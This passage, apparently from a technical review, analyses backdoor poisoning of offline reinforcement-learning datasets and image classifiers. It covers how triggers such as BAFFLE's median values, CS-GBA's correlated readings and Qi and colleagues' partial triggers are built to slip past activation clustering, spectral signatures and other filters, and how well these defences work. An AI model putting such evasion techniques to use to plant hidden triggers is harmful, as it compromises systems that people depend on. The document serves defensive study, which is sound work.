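The silhouette score was 0.74 for genuine data and 0.75 for poisoned data, a difference too small to reveal the poison. Both scores are far above the threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggested for classifiers, so a user who applied that threshold would have flagged the clean data too. The policy's activations formed two distinct clusters even without poison, perhaps because the car alternates between speeding up and slowing down.

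Wang and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator, then retrained it on a mixture of genuine and trigger samples, so this was not a test on an offline reinforcement learning dataset. They chose triggers that would be hard to distinguish from normal traffic, which makes the test harder than one with an obvious trigger.

### The test on BAFFLE

Gong and colleagues tested both methods on policies from nine offline algorithms, each trained on data with 10% of transitions poisoned. They fed each policy a mixture of poisoned and normal observations and collected the activations of its penultimate layer. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results.

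For activation clustering, they reduced the activations to three numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then ran k-means with two clusters and flagged a cluster if it contained less than 35% of the activations. This differs from the original method in several ways:

- Chen and colleagues kept ten components and found ICA more effective than PCA. With only three principal components, gait could take up two and skill the third, so PCA might discard the poison before the clustering starts.
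- Gong and colleagues do not describe any division by action, so the clusters have to separate the poison from the policy's whole range of behaviour.
- They judged clusters by size, whereas Chen and colleagues got the clearest results from reclassification. The 35% rule would have flagged two of Chen and colleagues' ten clean classes.

Gong and colleagues allowed the spectral method to delete 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records. At least one in six deleted records must therefore be clean, which limits precision to 83%. Deleting the same number of records at random would give a precision of 10%, a recall of 12%, and an F1 score of about 0.11.

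The table gives the reported averages over the nine algorithms.

| Task | Clustering precision | Clustering recall | Spectral precision | Spectral recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.4% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| Half-Cheetah | 5.1% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Walker2D | 18.7% | 35.9% | 19.0% | 30.5% |

On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, the spectral method did slightly worse than random deletion, and clustering was not clearly better than random. On Walker2D, however, both methods had nearly twice the precision of random deletion. On Carla-Lane, the driving task, clustering averaged 39.4% precision and 49.5% recall. Gong and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.34 across the two methods on that task. Since clustering scored 0.42, the spectral method must have scored about 0.26.

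Several of these averages don't match the individual results. The largest gap is in clustering precision on Hopper, where the individual results average 12.0% rather than 10.4%. The other gaps are 1.2 percentage points or less, and none of them changes the comparison with random flagging much.

### Large differences between algorithms

Individual scores vary widely around the averages. The next table gives F1 scores for each algorithm, with clustering first and spectral signatures second, except for Carla-Lane, where it gives only clustering. AWAC imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, and PLAS-P restricts the policy to actions that a generative model of the data can produce. The clustering scores for behavioural cloning and BCQ on Walker2D are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

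| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.06 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.68 |
| BCQ | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.42 | 0 |
| BEAR | 0.17 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0 |
| CQL | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.35 | 1.00 |
| IQL | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.94 |
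| PLAS-P | 0.22 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.17 | 0.12 |
| SAC (offline) | 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0 / 0 | 0.11 |
| TD3+BC | 0 / 0.15 | 0 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.92 |

On Carla-Lane, clustering with CQL found every poisoned observation and flagged no clean ones, but with BCQ on the same poisoned dataset it found nothing. Clustering with CQL also did well on Walker2D, with 98.7% precision and 70.0% recall, but failed completely on Half-Cheetah. Detection therefore depends heavily on the algorithm used for the test run, and no algorithm was reliable across all four tasks.

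Gong and colleagues suggest that Carla-Lane's poison was easier to find because its white patch contrasts sharply with the surrounding pixels. This contrast may help explain the higher average, but it doesn't explain why the same patch was easy to detect with four algorithms and nearly undetectable with the other five.

How well the policy learned the task might partly explain why clustering works for some algorithms and not others. On Carla-Lane, behavioural cloning, CQL and IQL had the highest normal returns, between 400 and 420, and clustering worked for all three. It failed for AWAC, BEAR, PLAS-P and SAC, whose returns were between −34 and 31. TD3+BC is an exception, with an F1 score of 0.92 despite a return of only 49. The pattern doesn't hold on Walker2D, where AWAC's normal return of 3,278 was close to CQL's 3,507, yet clustering found almost none of the poison with AWAC.

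The choice of network may also matter. Gong and colleagues refer to the penultimate layer of "the agent's network", but several of these algorithms train more than one network. BCQ, for example, trains a generative model and a critic, so users could reasonably take activations from different networks.

These results do not show how much mixed skill contributes to the problem. The Hopper data were medium-expert, as in the illustration above, while the Half-Cheetah and Walker2D data each came from a single medium policy. If mixed skill were the main obstacle, Hopper should have had the worst results, but Half-Cheetah did. A fairer test would compare medium and medium-expert data for the same robot.

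### Zero scores and inconsistent figures

An F1 score of zero can mean different things for the two methods. Clustering scores zero if neither cluster is small enough to flag, in which case the user deletes nothing. The spectral method always deletes a fixed number of records, so a zero means that none of the deleted records were poisoned. This happened in nine of its 27 results on the robot tasks, although random deletion would have caught about 12% of the poison. In those cases, the poisoned records must have been unusually close to the average in the direction that the method examined.

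BAFFLE's median-valued trigger may explain this, since it makes three readings less extreme and could make the activations less extreme too. Deleting 120,000 clean transitions and no poisoned ones from a dataset of a million would raise the poisoning rate from 10% to 11.4%.

Some of the reported figures do not fit the procedure that Gong and colleagues describe. If the spectral method deletes 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, recall has to be 1.2 times precision. Most of the results are close to this, but three on Walker2D are not:

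| Algorithm | Precision | Recall | Implied deletions, as a multiple of the poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 24.5% | 62.0% | 2.5 |
| PLAS-P | 9.6% | 50.2% | 5.2 |
| TD3+BC | 8.3% | 7.4% | 0.9 |

The F1 scores reported for these three results roughly match their precision and recall, so a single misprinted number is probably not the cause. The Walker2D average for spectral signatures is therefore less trustworthy than the other averages. If PLAS-P's figures are right, the method deleted about half the dataset with precision no better than chance.

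The clustering results have a similar problem. When 10% of the observations are poisoned and a cluster holds less than 35% of the data, its recall must be less than 3.5 times its precision. Behavioural cloning on Walker2D has a precision of 10.0% and a recall of 78.9%, which would require flagging about 79% of the observations. BCQ on Walker2D, BEAR on Half-Cheetah and PLAS-P on Carla-Lane also exceed the limit. Either Gong and colleagues did not apply the 35% rule in every case, or the mixture they tested contained a smaller share of poison than the training data. The near-perfect results for CQL and IQL on Carla-Lane fit the rule.

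Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which attempts to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model. It doesn't score records, but a user could search the records for a trigger it reconstructs. It identified a trigger in one of the nine policies on Walker2D, one of the nine on Carla-Lane, and none on the other two tasks. Gong and colleagues note that this kind of reconstruction is difficult because BAFFLE has no single target action.

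### Comparing several test runs

Because success depends so much on the algorithm, a user could train several policies and compare the records each one flags. In the Walker2D test, the clusters flagged with IQL contained all the poisoned records and many clean ones, while those flagged with CQL contained 70% of the poisoned records and almost nothing else. Every poisoned record flagged with CQL was therefore also flagged with IQL. This much overlap would be very unlikely by chance, since IQL flagged only about 28% of the observations.

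Agreement between two policies narrows the set of records to inspect, but it doesn't prove that those records are poisoned. Both policies may separate an expert's data from a beginner's, or walking from falling. If the flagged records come from many different trajectories and share the same three velocity readings, poison is a much better explanation than skill.

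## Triggers that match the data distribution

A distribution-matched trigger is built from values that also occur in clean data. Each of the three velocity readings in BAFFLE's trigger is ordinary, but thousands of rows with the same three readings would reveal the attack. A trigger can match the clean data in three ways, and each defeats different filters.

| What matches the clean data | Example | Filters it defeats | Checks that may still work |
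|---|---|---|---|
| Each value on its own | Three velocities at their medians | Range and percentile checks | Mahalanobis distance, exact repeats, physical consistency |
| The combination of values | A situation that also arises in normal operation | Any test that scores the observation alone | Checks on the action, reward and next state |
| The activations | Poisoned images that a network represents much like clean ones | Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Any check on the raw records |

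A trigger can match the data distribution in some respects but not others. BAFFLE's trigger values are each common in the data, but they may rarely occur together. Whether poisoned observations produce activations like those of clean ones depends on the network as well as the trigger. On Carla-Lane, clustering the activations found every poisoned observation for the agent trained with CQL and none for the agent trained with BCQ.

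### Values that are common on their own

Some triggers are not designed to match the data. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a paper on backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, gives examples such as a Hopper body angle of 5. If the unit is radians, that is about four-fifths of a full turn, and a range check would flag it.

BAFFLE is at the other extreme, with a trigger that uses median values. A range check removes the highest and lowest values in a column first, so it would remove the median last.

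Zhao's attack, CS-GBA, falls in between. The attacker picks a reading that is strongly correlated with others, sets it to its 95th percentile and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The new value is within the normal range but conflicts with the readings that usually move with it, and the policy learns to recognise this conflict.

The method doesn't quite preserve each reading's own distribution, although Zhao says it does. If an attacker poisons 5% of a million transitions, 50,000 rows will contain exactly the same value. The share of records at or above the old 95th percentile will also rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

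### A worked example with two readings

Suppose two readings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The attacker sets the first to its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. If the second is at its mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

*d*² = 1.645² / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.95, the poisoned record's *d*² is about 27.8. Only one clean record in a thousand exceeds 13.8, so a test with that cutoff flags the poisoned record. With a correlation of 0.5, its *d*² is about 3.6, which about one in six clean records exceed, so it passes. The test flags this record only if the correlation is above about 0.90.

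The second reading will vary around its mean. If it varies as it does in clean data, the same cutoff gives the following recall.

| Trigger value | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 25% |
| 95th percentile | 2% | 70% |

These figures assume that the user knows the clean covariance. If 5% of the records contain the 95th-percentile trigger and the user estimates the covariance from the whole dataset, the estimated correlation is 0.87 instead of 0.95, and recall drops from 70% to about 36%.

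Adding more readings makes the test weaker. For Walker2D's 17 readings, the one-in-a-thousand cutoff is about 41, and the 16 unchanged readings contribute about 16 on average. If the other readings predict an average value for the changed one, a typical poisoned record exceeds the cutoff only when their correlation with it is at least about 0.94. A user could instead predict each reading from the other 16 and flag large errors. With a one-in-a-thousand cutoff for each reading, a correlation of about 0.87 would be enough, but the 17 tests together could flag up to 1.7% of clean records.

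### How CS-GBA works and how well

Zhao's attacker first trains a value network on the clean data and uses it to choose which transitions to poison. The choice depends on the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a transition's estimated value and the value implied by its reward and next state:

error = | *r* + γ max_*a′* *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) |

The attacker poisons the 5% of transitions with the largest errors. These may cluster around stumbles and falls, which would make the poison less evenly spread than BAFFLE's.

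To create each harmful action, the attacker starts from the recorded one and takes small steps that lower its estimated value:

*a* ← *a* − η ∇_*a* *Q*(*s̃*, *a*)

Here *s̃* is the state with the trigger and η is the step size. Taking only a few small steps keeps the new action close to one in the data, so a conservative algorithm is less likely to reject it. Zhao's text pairs this action with the maximum reward, but the pseudocode appears to use the 75th percentile, as in BAFFLE. The difference matters because a defender would easily notice 50,000 rewards at exactly the maximum.

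Zhao compared CS-GBA, which poisoned 5% of transitions, with a new run of BAFFLE, which poisoned 10%. The table gives the average returns of CQL policies trained on Walker2D's medium data. Lower returns when the trigger is present mean a more damaging attack.

| When the trigger appears | BAFFLE | CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,402 | 3,430 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 |
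| Every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 |
| 5 consecutive steps | 3,258 | 1,973 |
| 10 consecutive steps | 2,655 | 1,769 |
| 20 consecutive steps | 2,175 | 1,791 |

CS-GBA did more damage with half as much poison, but its advantage fell from 884 points when the trigger appeared every 10 steps to 68 when it appeared every 20.

Results for the same attack also vary between papers. Gong and colleagues reported a return of 2,297 for BAFFLE with CQL when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, 961 points higher than in Zhao's run. That gap is larger than the 884-point difference between the two attacks in Zhao's runs at that interval.

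The results on Hopper were mixed too. When the trigger appeared every 10 steps, CS-GBA cut BCQ's return to 1,139, compared with 2,043 for BAFFLE. When the trigger appeared on 20 consecutive steps, BAFFLE cut the return slightly more.

Zhao did not run any dataset filter. Zhao's evidence that CS-GBA is hard to detect is that the policies performed normally without the trigger and the backdoor survived training with CQL, IQL and BCQ. Zhao describes the backdoor's survival as bypassing those algorithms' out-of-distribution detection, but conservative algorithms only penalise or avoid rare actions and do not inspect records for tampering. Surviving CQL is therefore weak evidence about whether CS-GBA would survive a Mahalanobis test or a check of the next state.

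### Combinations that occur naturally

A trigger is harder to find if the whole observation containing it could have occurred without an attacker. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) define an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. They call any other trigger, such as a greyed-out corner of a game screen, "simple".

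Their main example is LavaWorld, a grid in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava crosses the grid, which also contains a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger is a T or cross formed by the line and the river, which can occur in the ordinary game. During training, the agent was rewarded for stepping into the lava whenever it saw this pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test runs without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 runs with it.

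In a second example, four pursuers have to surround a target that moves at random. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer to stop when it was one step from completing the capture. The trigger is a situation that arises in any successful chase. The trigger for the traffic-control backdoor in *Stop-and-Go* is similarly a combination of plausible speeds and distances.

The definition depends on what is possible rather than what is common, so an in-distribution trigger can still be rare enough for a density test to find. The definition may also exclude CS-GBA, because Zhao says the attack exploits physically mutually exclusive readings, which the environment could never produce together.

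Ashcraft and Karra suggest that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because most detection methods look for anomalies, but they did not test this. They also trained their policies online, in environments they had altered, so their results don't show how much poison an offline dataset would need. Zhao argues that conservative algorithms penalise triggers far from the data, citing a 2025 follow-up by Ashcraft and colleagues.

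In an offline version of LavaWorld, an attacker could record real episodes in which the trigger appears and the player walks into the lava. The observations, actions and next states would all be genuine, and so would the rewards unless the attacker raised them.

A trigger can also be a sequence of individually ordinary observations. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence for deployed policies, distinguishes instant triggers, which occupy one step, from sequential ones, which span several. *BLAST* (2025), a paper on attacking teams of cooperating policies, describes as highly concealed the same researchers' earlier triggers, which spread across time or across both time and space. A filter that scores each observation separately cannot detect an unusual order, so the user would have to score windows of several steps. Sequential triggers only work on policies with some memory, such as the Decision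 Transformer. The robot policies in BAFFLE's tests receive only the current observation and could not recognise a sequence unless that observation contained traces of the earlier steps.

### Activations that overlap

An attacker can also try to make the trained network represent poisoned and clean records in much the same way. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this to image classifiers in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, using a two-part attack that changes only the training data.

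- **Correctly labelled images with the trigger.** In an ordinary backdoor attack, every image with the trigger gets the attacker's label, so the network can rely on the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues give some of these images their true labels. The network then has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image, which brings its activations closer to those for clean images.
- **Weaker and more varied triggers in training.** In one version, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. Qi and colleagues cut it into 16 pieces and put a random half of them on each poisoned image, so that the poisoned images don't form a tight cluster. After training, they use the full trigger at greater strength, which makes up for some of the lost effect.

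They tested four filters that use activations, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. The strongest was SPECTRE, a more recent method that also looks for a separate group of activations. It removed at least 96% of the poison in each of six standard attacks on CIFAR-10. No filter removed more than 13.3% of the mislabelled poison in either version of the new attack. After filtering and retraining, the trigger still produced the attacker's label at least 62% of the time with one version and 93% with the other.

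In an offline dataset, the counterpart of a correctly labelled image would be a record that contains the trigger but keeps its sensible action and true reward. Qi and colleagues did not test policies, and the effect would probably depend on the algorithm. Behavioural cloning often produces a single action for each state, so training it on both good and bad actions might produce a compromise between them. A value-based method selects whichever action appears more valuable, so if the harmful action has a raised reward, the sensible records might do little to weaken the backdoor.

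None of this hides the poison from checks on the raw records, such as comparing each action with the next state.

### What concealment costs the attacker

A policy can respond to a trigger only if it can tell the trigger apart from normal states, which limits how closely the trigger can match clean data. When clean records resemble the trigger, poisoned records make up a smaller share of the records that seem to contain it. Clean failures reduce the precision of a filter based on returns in the same way.

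The fraction of poisoned records among those that seem to contain the trigger shows how consistently the dataset pairs the trigger with harmful actions. It is also the precision of a filter that is given the trigger and deletes all of those records. An attacker who makes the trigger more common in clean data lowers the filter's precision but also weakens the association that the policy learns between the trigger and harmful actions.

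Suppose 10% of records are poisoned, and the policy cannot distinguish the median of a reading from any other value in the middle tenth of its column. If the trigger uses one reading, about 53% of the records that match it are poisoned. If it uses three independent readings, only one clean record in a thousand matches all three, and the poisoned share of matches rises to 99%. This may partly explain why BAFFLE works with median values.

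Too much overlap could also harm normal performance, because the policy might take the harmful action in clean states that resemble the trigger. Zhao tested this by replacing CS-GBA's trigger with a median one and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The table gives the returns of the CQL policies.

| Task | Median, no trigger shown | 95th percentile, no trigger shown | Median, every 10 steps | 95th percentile, every 10 steps |
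|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 978 | 1,941 | 32 | 33 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,702 | 4,726 | 3,304 | 2,873 |
| Walker2D | 3,195 | 3,430 | 2,741 | 452 |

Zhao concludes that the median trigger caused the collapse on Hopper because the policy confused it with normal states. But Hopper's normal return also fell when Zhao kept the 95th-percentile trigger, to 997 after changing only how the attacker chose actions and to 937 after only raising the share of poisoned transitions from 5% to 10%. CQL may simply be unstable on this dataset. In Gong and colleagues' tests, median triggers reduced normal performance by only 3.0% on Walker2D and 0.3% on Half-Cheetah.

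The Walker2D results are better evidence that a distinctive trigger is more effective. When the trigger appeared every 10 steps, the 95th-percentile version cut the return to 452, while the median version left it at 2,741. The 95th-percentile version was also more damaging when the trigger appeared on consecutive steps, but not when it appeared every 20 steps. In the two-reading example, the 95th-percentile trigger was also easier to detect, with 70% recall compared with 25%.

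Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly. They kept 150 mislabelled images in the training data and varied the number of correctly labelled images that carried the trigger. The middle column shows how often the backdoor worked before any filtering.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Backdoor success | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
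| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Adding 200 of these correctly labelled images hid the poison completely from SPECTRE. This made the backdoor less reliable, but it still worked about three-quarters of the time. Using much more poison made the attack easier to detect again, because with 1,000 mislabelled images the network learned a strong response to the trigger despite the correctly labelled ones.

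### Why detection needs assumptions

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one test with images, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier then tended to label other things as cats when they had hats on. An unpoisoned collection of photographs could easily contain correctly labeled cats in hats too.

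An attacker may not need to change the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to other images made an ordinary classifier label them "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect.

The logic applies to any filter whose only input is the dataset. If honest collection and an attack could produce exactly the same file, the filter has to give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

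The same thing could happen with a walking robot. Suppose the robot stumbled whenever its left foot landed at a certain angle while the data was being recorded. A policy cloned from that data would learn to stumble too, and anyone who could make the foot land at that angle could make the robot fall. An attacker with a simulator could deliberately record the same episodes, and no one could tell from the file whether the stumbling was accidental or planted.

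Filtering can still help, but detection depends on knowing something beyond the records themselves. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that there is almost no formal description of how image datasets are distributed. Robot data have more known structure, because physical laws connect each state to the next and a formula often determines the reward. A user who knows these rules can show that a BAFFLE record is false, even if its trigger looks natural.

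### Assumptions that restore detection

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions behind existing defences, each of which an attack or an awkward dataset can break.

- **Poisoned and clean examples have different activations.** Clustering and spectral signatures need this, and Qi and colleagues' attack was designed to violate it.
- **The trigger has a particular form**, such as a small patch. A hat does not fit this description.
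- **Poisoned examples don't improve performance on clean ones.** This can fail when the poisoned examples have correct labels. It might also fail for real robot failures marked with a trigger, since some methods learn from failures.
- **The important features of the clean data are common.** A defender can then train on separate parts of the dataset and combine the results, which guarantees protection against a limited number of poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many useful features are rare. In one AntMaze dataset, only 1.2% of episodes reach the goal.

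They propose a different assumption: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature φ is any property that an input either has or lacks. Let *g*_φ(*k*) be the network's average performance on unseen examples with the feature when exactly *k* training examples have it. The feature's strength is the improvement from adding one more:

*s*_φ(*k*) = *g*_φ(*k* + 1) − *g*_φ(*k*)

A successful backdoor should be strong at some value of *k*, because the network starts with no response to the trigger and ends with a reliable one. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger instead.

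The method measures strength by training 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset, and estimating how much each training example affects a network's performance on every other example. Poisoned examples strongly reinforce one another, so the method searches for the groups that do this most and removes the examples that appear most often in those groups.

In eight tests on CIFAR-10, filtering raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In the first test, activation clustering left accuracy on images with the trigger at about 20%, the same as with no defence.

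The assumption failed at first in one test where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the data contained enough poison to teach the network the backdoor, so adding one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. BAFFLE's 100,000 poisoned transitions could cause the same problem more severely, and the user wouldn't know how small the training subsets had to be.

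Training time is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues took 3.90 hours to train IQL on Walker2D's medium-replay data. At that speed, 100,000 runs on the full dataset would take about 45 years on one machine, though smaller subsets or shorter runs would reduce this.

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature seems less suitable for mixed-quality robot data. The strongest feature might instead be a posture typical of the expert's gait, which helps the robot walk well and is no use to an attacker. A filter that removed the records containing that posture would delete the best data and leave the poisoned records.

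## Comparing suspect data with a trusted reference set

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument does not rule out defenses that use information from outside the dataset. One source of such information is a trusted reference set, a small collection of records the defender knows to be clean. The defender can then check whether a record resembles the clean ones, rather than whether it is rare.

Comparing suspect data with a trusted set helps most when the poison isn't rare, as with the dense group of similar states that BAFFLE creates. Ten trusted Walker2D trajectories contain at most 10,000 transitions, and probably none of them would have all three velocities as close to their medians as BAFFLE's states do.

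### From comparison to weight

Pandian and Baheri's *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* compares whole trajectories. It deletes nothing, but gives suspicious trajectories less influence on training.

1. A discriminator, which is a network with an output *d* between 0 and 1, learns to distinguish reference trajectories (labelled 1) from suspect ones (labelled 0). Training draws equally from both sets.
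2. Each suspect trajectory τ gets a weight based on *d*: weight(τ) = max(0.001, min(*d*/(1 − *d*), 2))
3. The policy learns by behavioural cloning on the suspect data, with each trajectory's loss multiplied by its weight.

The ratio *d*/(1 − *d*) estimates *p*_clean(τ)/*p*(τ), where *p*_clean is the distribution of clean trajectories and *p* is the distribution of the suspect dataset. If a fraction α of the suspect dataset is poisoned, multiplying the ratio by 1 − α gives the probability that the trajectory is clean.

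Suppose 20% of trajectories are poisoned and the discriminator gives a 1,000-step trajectory a *d* of 0.2. The ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is within the limits, so the weight is also 0.25. Since 80% of trajectories are clean, the chance that this one is clean is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%. If the cloning loss averages 1.5 per step, the trajectory adds 375 to the total loss instead of 1,500.

A trajectory that is certainly clean has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25. This corresponds to a *d* of only 0.56, because most suspect trajectories are clean too. The limits matter only for extreme outputs. For example, a *d* of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, which the formula cuts to 2.

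A user could turn this into a filter by deleting every trajectory whose weight is below some threshold. Deleting trajectories at the lower limit would change little, since each counts only a thousandth as much as a trajectory with a weight of 1.

### What Pandian and Baheri tested

Pandian and Baheri used medium data for Half-Cheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2D. They corrupted 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the trajectories in one of four ways. They averaged results over five random seeds, with 50 test runs per configuration.

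| What they corrupted | Change to each affected trajectory | Does behavioural cloning use the changed values? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range | Yes |
| States | Noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each reading's | Yes |
| Transitions | Next states in the later part shuffled | Only if the next state has no separate copy |
| Rewards | Positive rewards made negative | No |

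They report that weighted cloning kept over 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted. It beat the best of plain cloning and the conservative algorithms BCQ and BRAC in over 93% of the settings. Its gains were largest when actions were corrupted, averaging 122%. It sometimes did 3–7% worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah when the states had a little noise.

None of the four corruptions includes a trigger, and the test runs took place in clean environments, so a policy with a working backdoor could have earned a perfect score. The corruptions also change many steps of each affected trajectory, which gives the discriminator far more evidence than a brief trigger would.

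### Problems with the reported results

Pandian and Baheri's returns are surprisingly high for medium data. On Walker2D's medium dataset, the documentation of robomimic, a robot-learning toolkit, lists returns of 3,426 to 3,806 for BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL. Pandian and Baheri report 6,000 to 6,500 for weighted cloning, well above even the 4,921 average of the expert recordings described earlier. On Half-Cheetah, robomimic lists 5,379 to 5,664, while weighted cloning stayed above 10,000 with corrupted actions. A different simulator version or stronger training data might explain the gap, but the paper describes the datasets as D4RL's medium ones.

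The results at 100% contamination are harder to explain. On Half-Cheetah, weighted cloning reached a return of over 10,000 even though every trajectory in the dataset had noisy actions, while plain cloning reached about 2,500. If the discriminator classifies every trajectory as corrupted, they all get a weight of 0.001. Equal weights only rescale the loss, and the Adam optimiser used in the experiment largely cancels this rescaling, so the two methods should produce similar policies. Training the policy on the clean reference trajectories as well could explain the gap, but according to the paper, they only guide the weights.

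Plain cloning ignores rewards, so flipping them should leave its performance unchanged. Yet the paper summarises its retained performance as roughly 1 − 0.8α, with no exception for corrupted rewards. The formula also predicts an 80% loss at full contamination, but plain cloning's performance on Walker2D with noisy states fell only from about 6,500 to 4,500, a loss of 31%.

### How far the guarantee goes

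Pandian and Baheri also prove a limit on the gap between the weighted loss and the loss on clean data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

2*C* × *R*_*N* + *B*√(2*C*² log(2/δ)/*N*) + *B*(1 + *C*)² × *e*_d + *B* × *e*_clip

Here *C* is the upper limit on the weights, *N* is the number of trajectories, *R*_*N* measures how flexible the set of possible policies is, and *B* is the largest possible loss on a trajectory. The term *e*_d is the discriminator's average error, and *e*_clip is the bias from clipping.

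The upper limit causes no bias if *C* is at least 1/(1 − α), the highest ratio any trajectory can have. With *C* = 2, this holds for contamination up to 50%.

| Corrupted share of trajectories | Highest possible ratio | Largest bias from the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.2*B* |
| 80% | 5 | 0.6*B* |
| 100% | No finite limit | The proof does not apply |

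Contamination above 50% doesn't necessarily harm the policy. If the discriminator separates the data perfectly at 60% contamination, every clean trajectory gets a weight of 2 instead of 2.5, so their weights relative to one another stay the same. At 100%, however, the suspect data has no clean trajectories to favour, which violates the proof's assumption that they can appear there.

The discriminator's accuracy may be a bigger limitation. With *C* = 2, the formula multiplies the discriminator's average error by 9*B*, so an error of about 0.11 allows a gap as large as the largest possible loss. The lower limit also causes a small bias whenever a trajectory's true ratio is below 0.001.

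### When the discriminator measures skill

The proof assumes that the reference set and the clean part of the suspect data come from the same distribution. In the experiment, the reference set was 20% of the "expert trajectories", while the training data were medium trajectories. The paper also uses "expert" for clean data in general, so the references may have been clean medium trajectories. If they were expert trajectories in D4RL's sense, the discriminator could learn the difference between expert and medium behavior, which is easier to learn than the difference between clean and corrupted data.

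On Walker2D, expert recordings average a reward of about 4.9 per step and medium ones about 3.4, mostly because the expert walks faster. A discriminator could separate the two sets by speed alone and give every medium trajectory, clean or poisoned, a weight of 0.001.

Mixed-quality data can make the result more misleading. The table shows the ideal weights when the discriminator recognises all the poison in a dataset with equal numbers of expert and medium trajectories, 10% of each poisoned.

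| Trusted references | Clean expert trajectory | Clean medium trajectory | Poisoned trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 90% expert, 10% medium | 2 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| Half expert, half medium | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.001 |

If the reference set contains only expert trajectories, clean medium data get the same weight as the poison. If the discriminator also fails to detect the trigger, poisoned expert trajectories keep full weight. Deleting the low-weight half of 1,000 trajectories would then remove 450 clean trajectories and 50 of the 100 poisoned ones, giving the same 10% precision and 50% recall as random deletion.

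Experiments on imitation learning support the concern that such discriminators measure skill. In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) developed the closest forerunner of density-ratio weighting. They trained a discriminator with references drawn from the highest-return trajectories, then used it to compare nine policies on each of three tasks. Its average output ranked almost every pair of policies in the same order as their true returns. This is only indirect evidence about discriminators that receive trajectories alone, because theirs also receives the probability that the policy gives to each action.

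Sensitivity to skill helps when the goal is to find expert data. In one Walker2D test, Xu and colleagues hid nine expert trajectories among 1,000 trajectories of random actions and used another expert trajectory as the reference. Their method had a normalised score of 90.1, with wide variation between runs, compared with 45.8 for cloning the reference alone and 0.4 for cloning the mixture. The method scored best in 21 of 24 tests that combined expert data with much poorer data, but in only six of 12 tests on ordinary mixed datasets.

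*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) also reports that a method's performance depends on the data. The supplementary data was either noisy expert recordings or the full replay of a policy's training. The method by Xu and colleagues and DemoDICE each performed well on only one of these, while a method that estimated the density ratio directly performed well on both.

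### Correcting for good records in the suspect data

A flexible discriminator can memorise which trajectories are in the reference set. It then gives every reference a *d* near 1 and every suspect trajectory a *d* near 0, even if both sets are clean. To counter this, Xu and colleagues treat the suspect records as unlabelled instead of bad. If η is the share of unlabelled records that are good, they minimise

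η E_ref[−log *d*] + E_suspect[−log(1 − *d*)] − η E_ref[−log(1 − *d*)]

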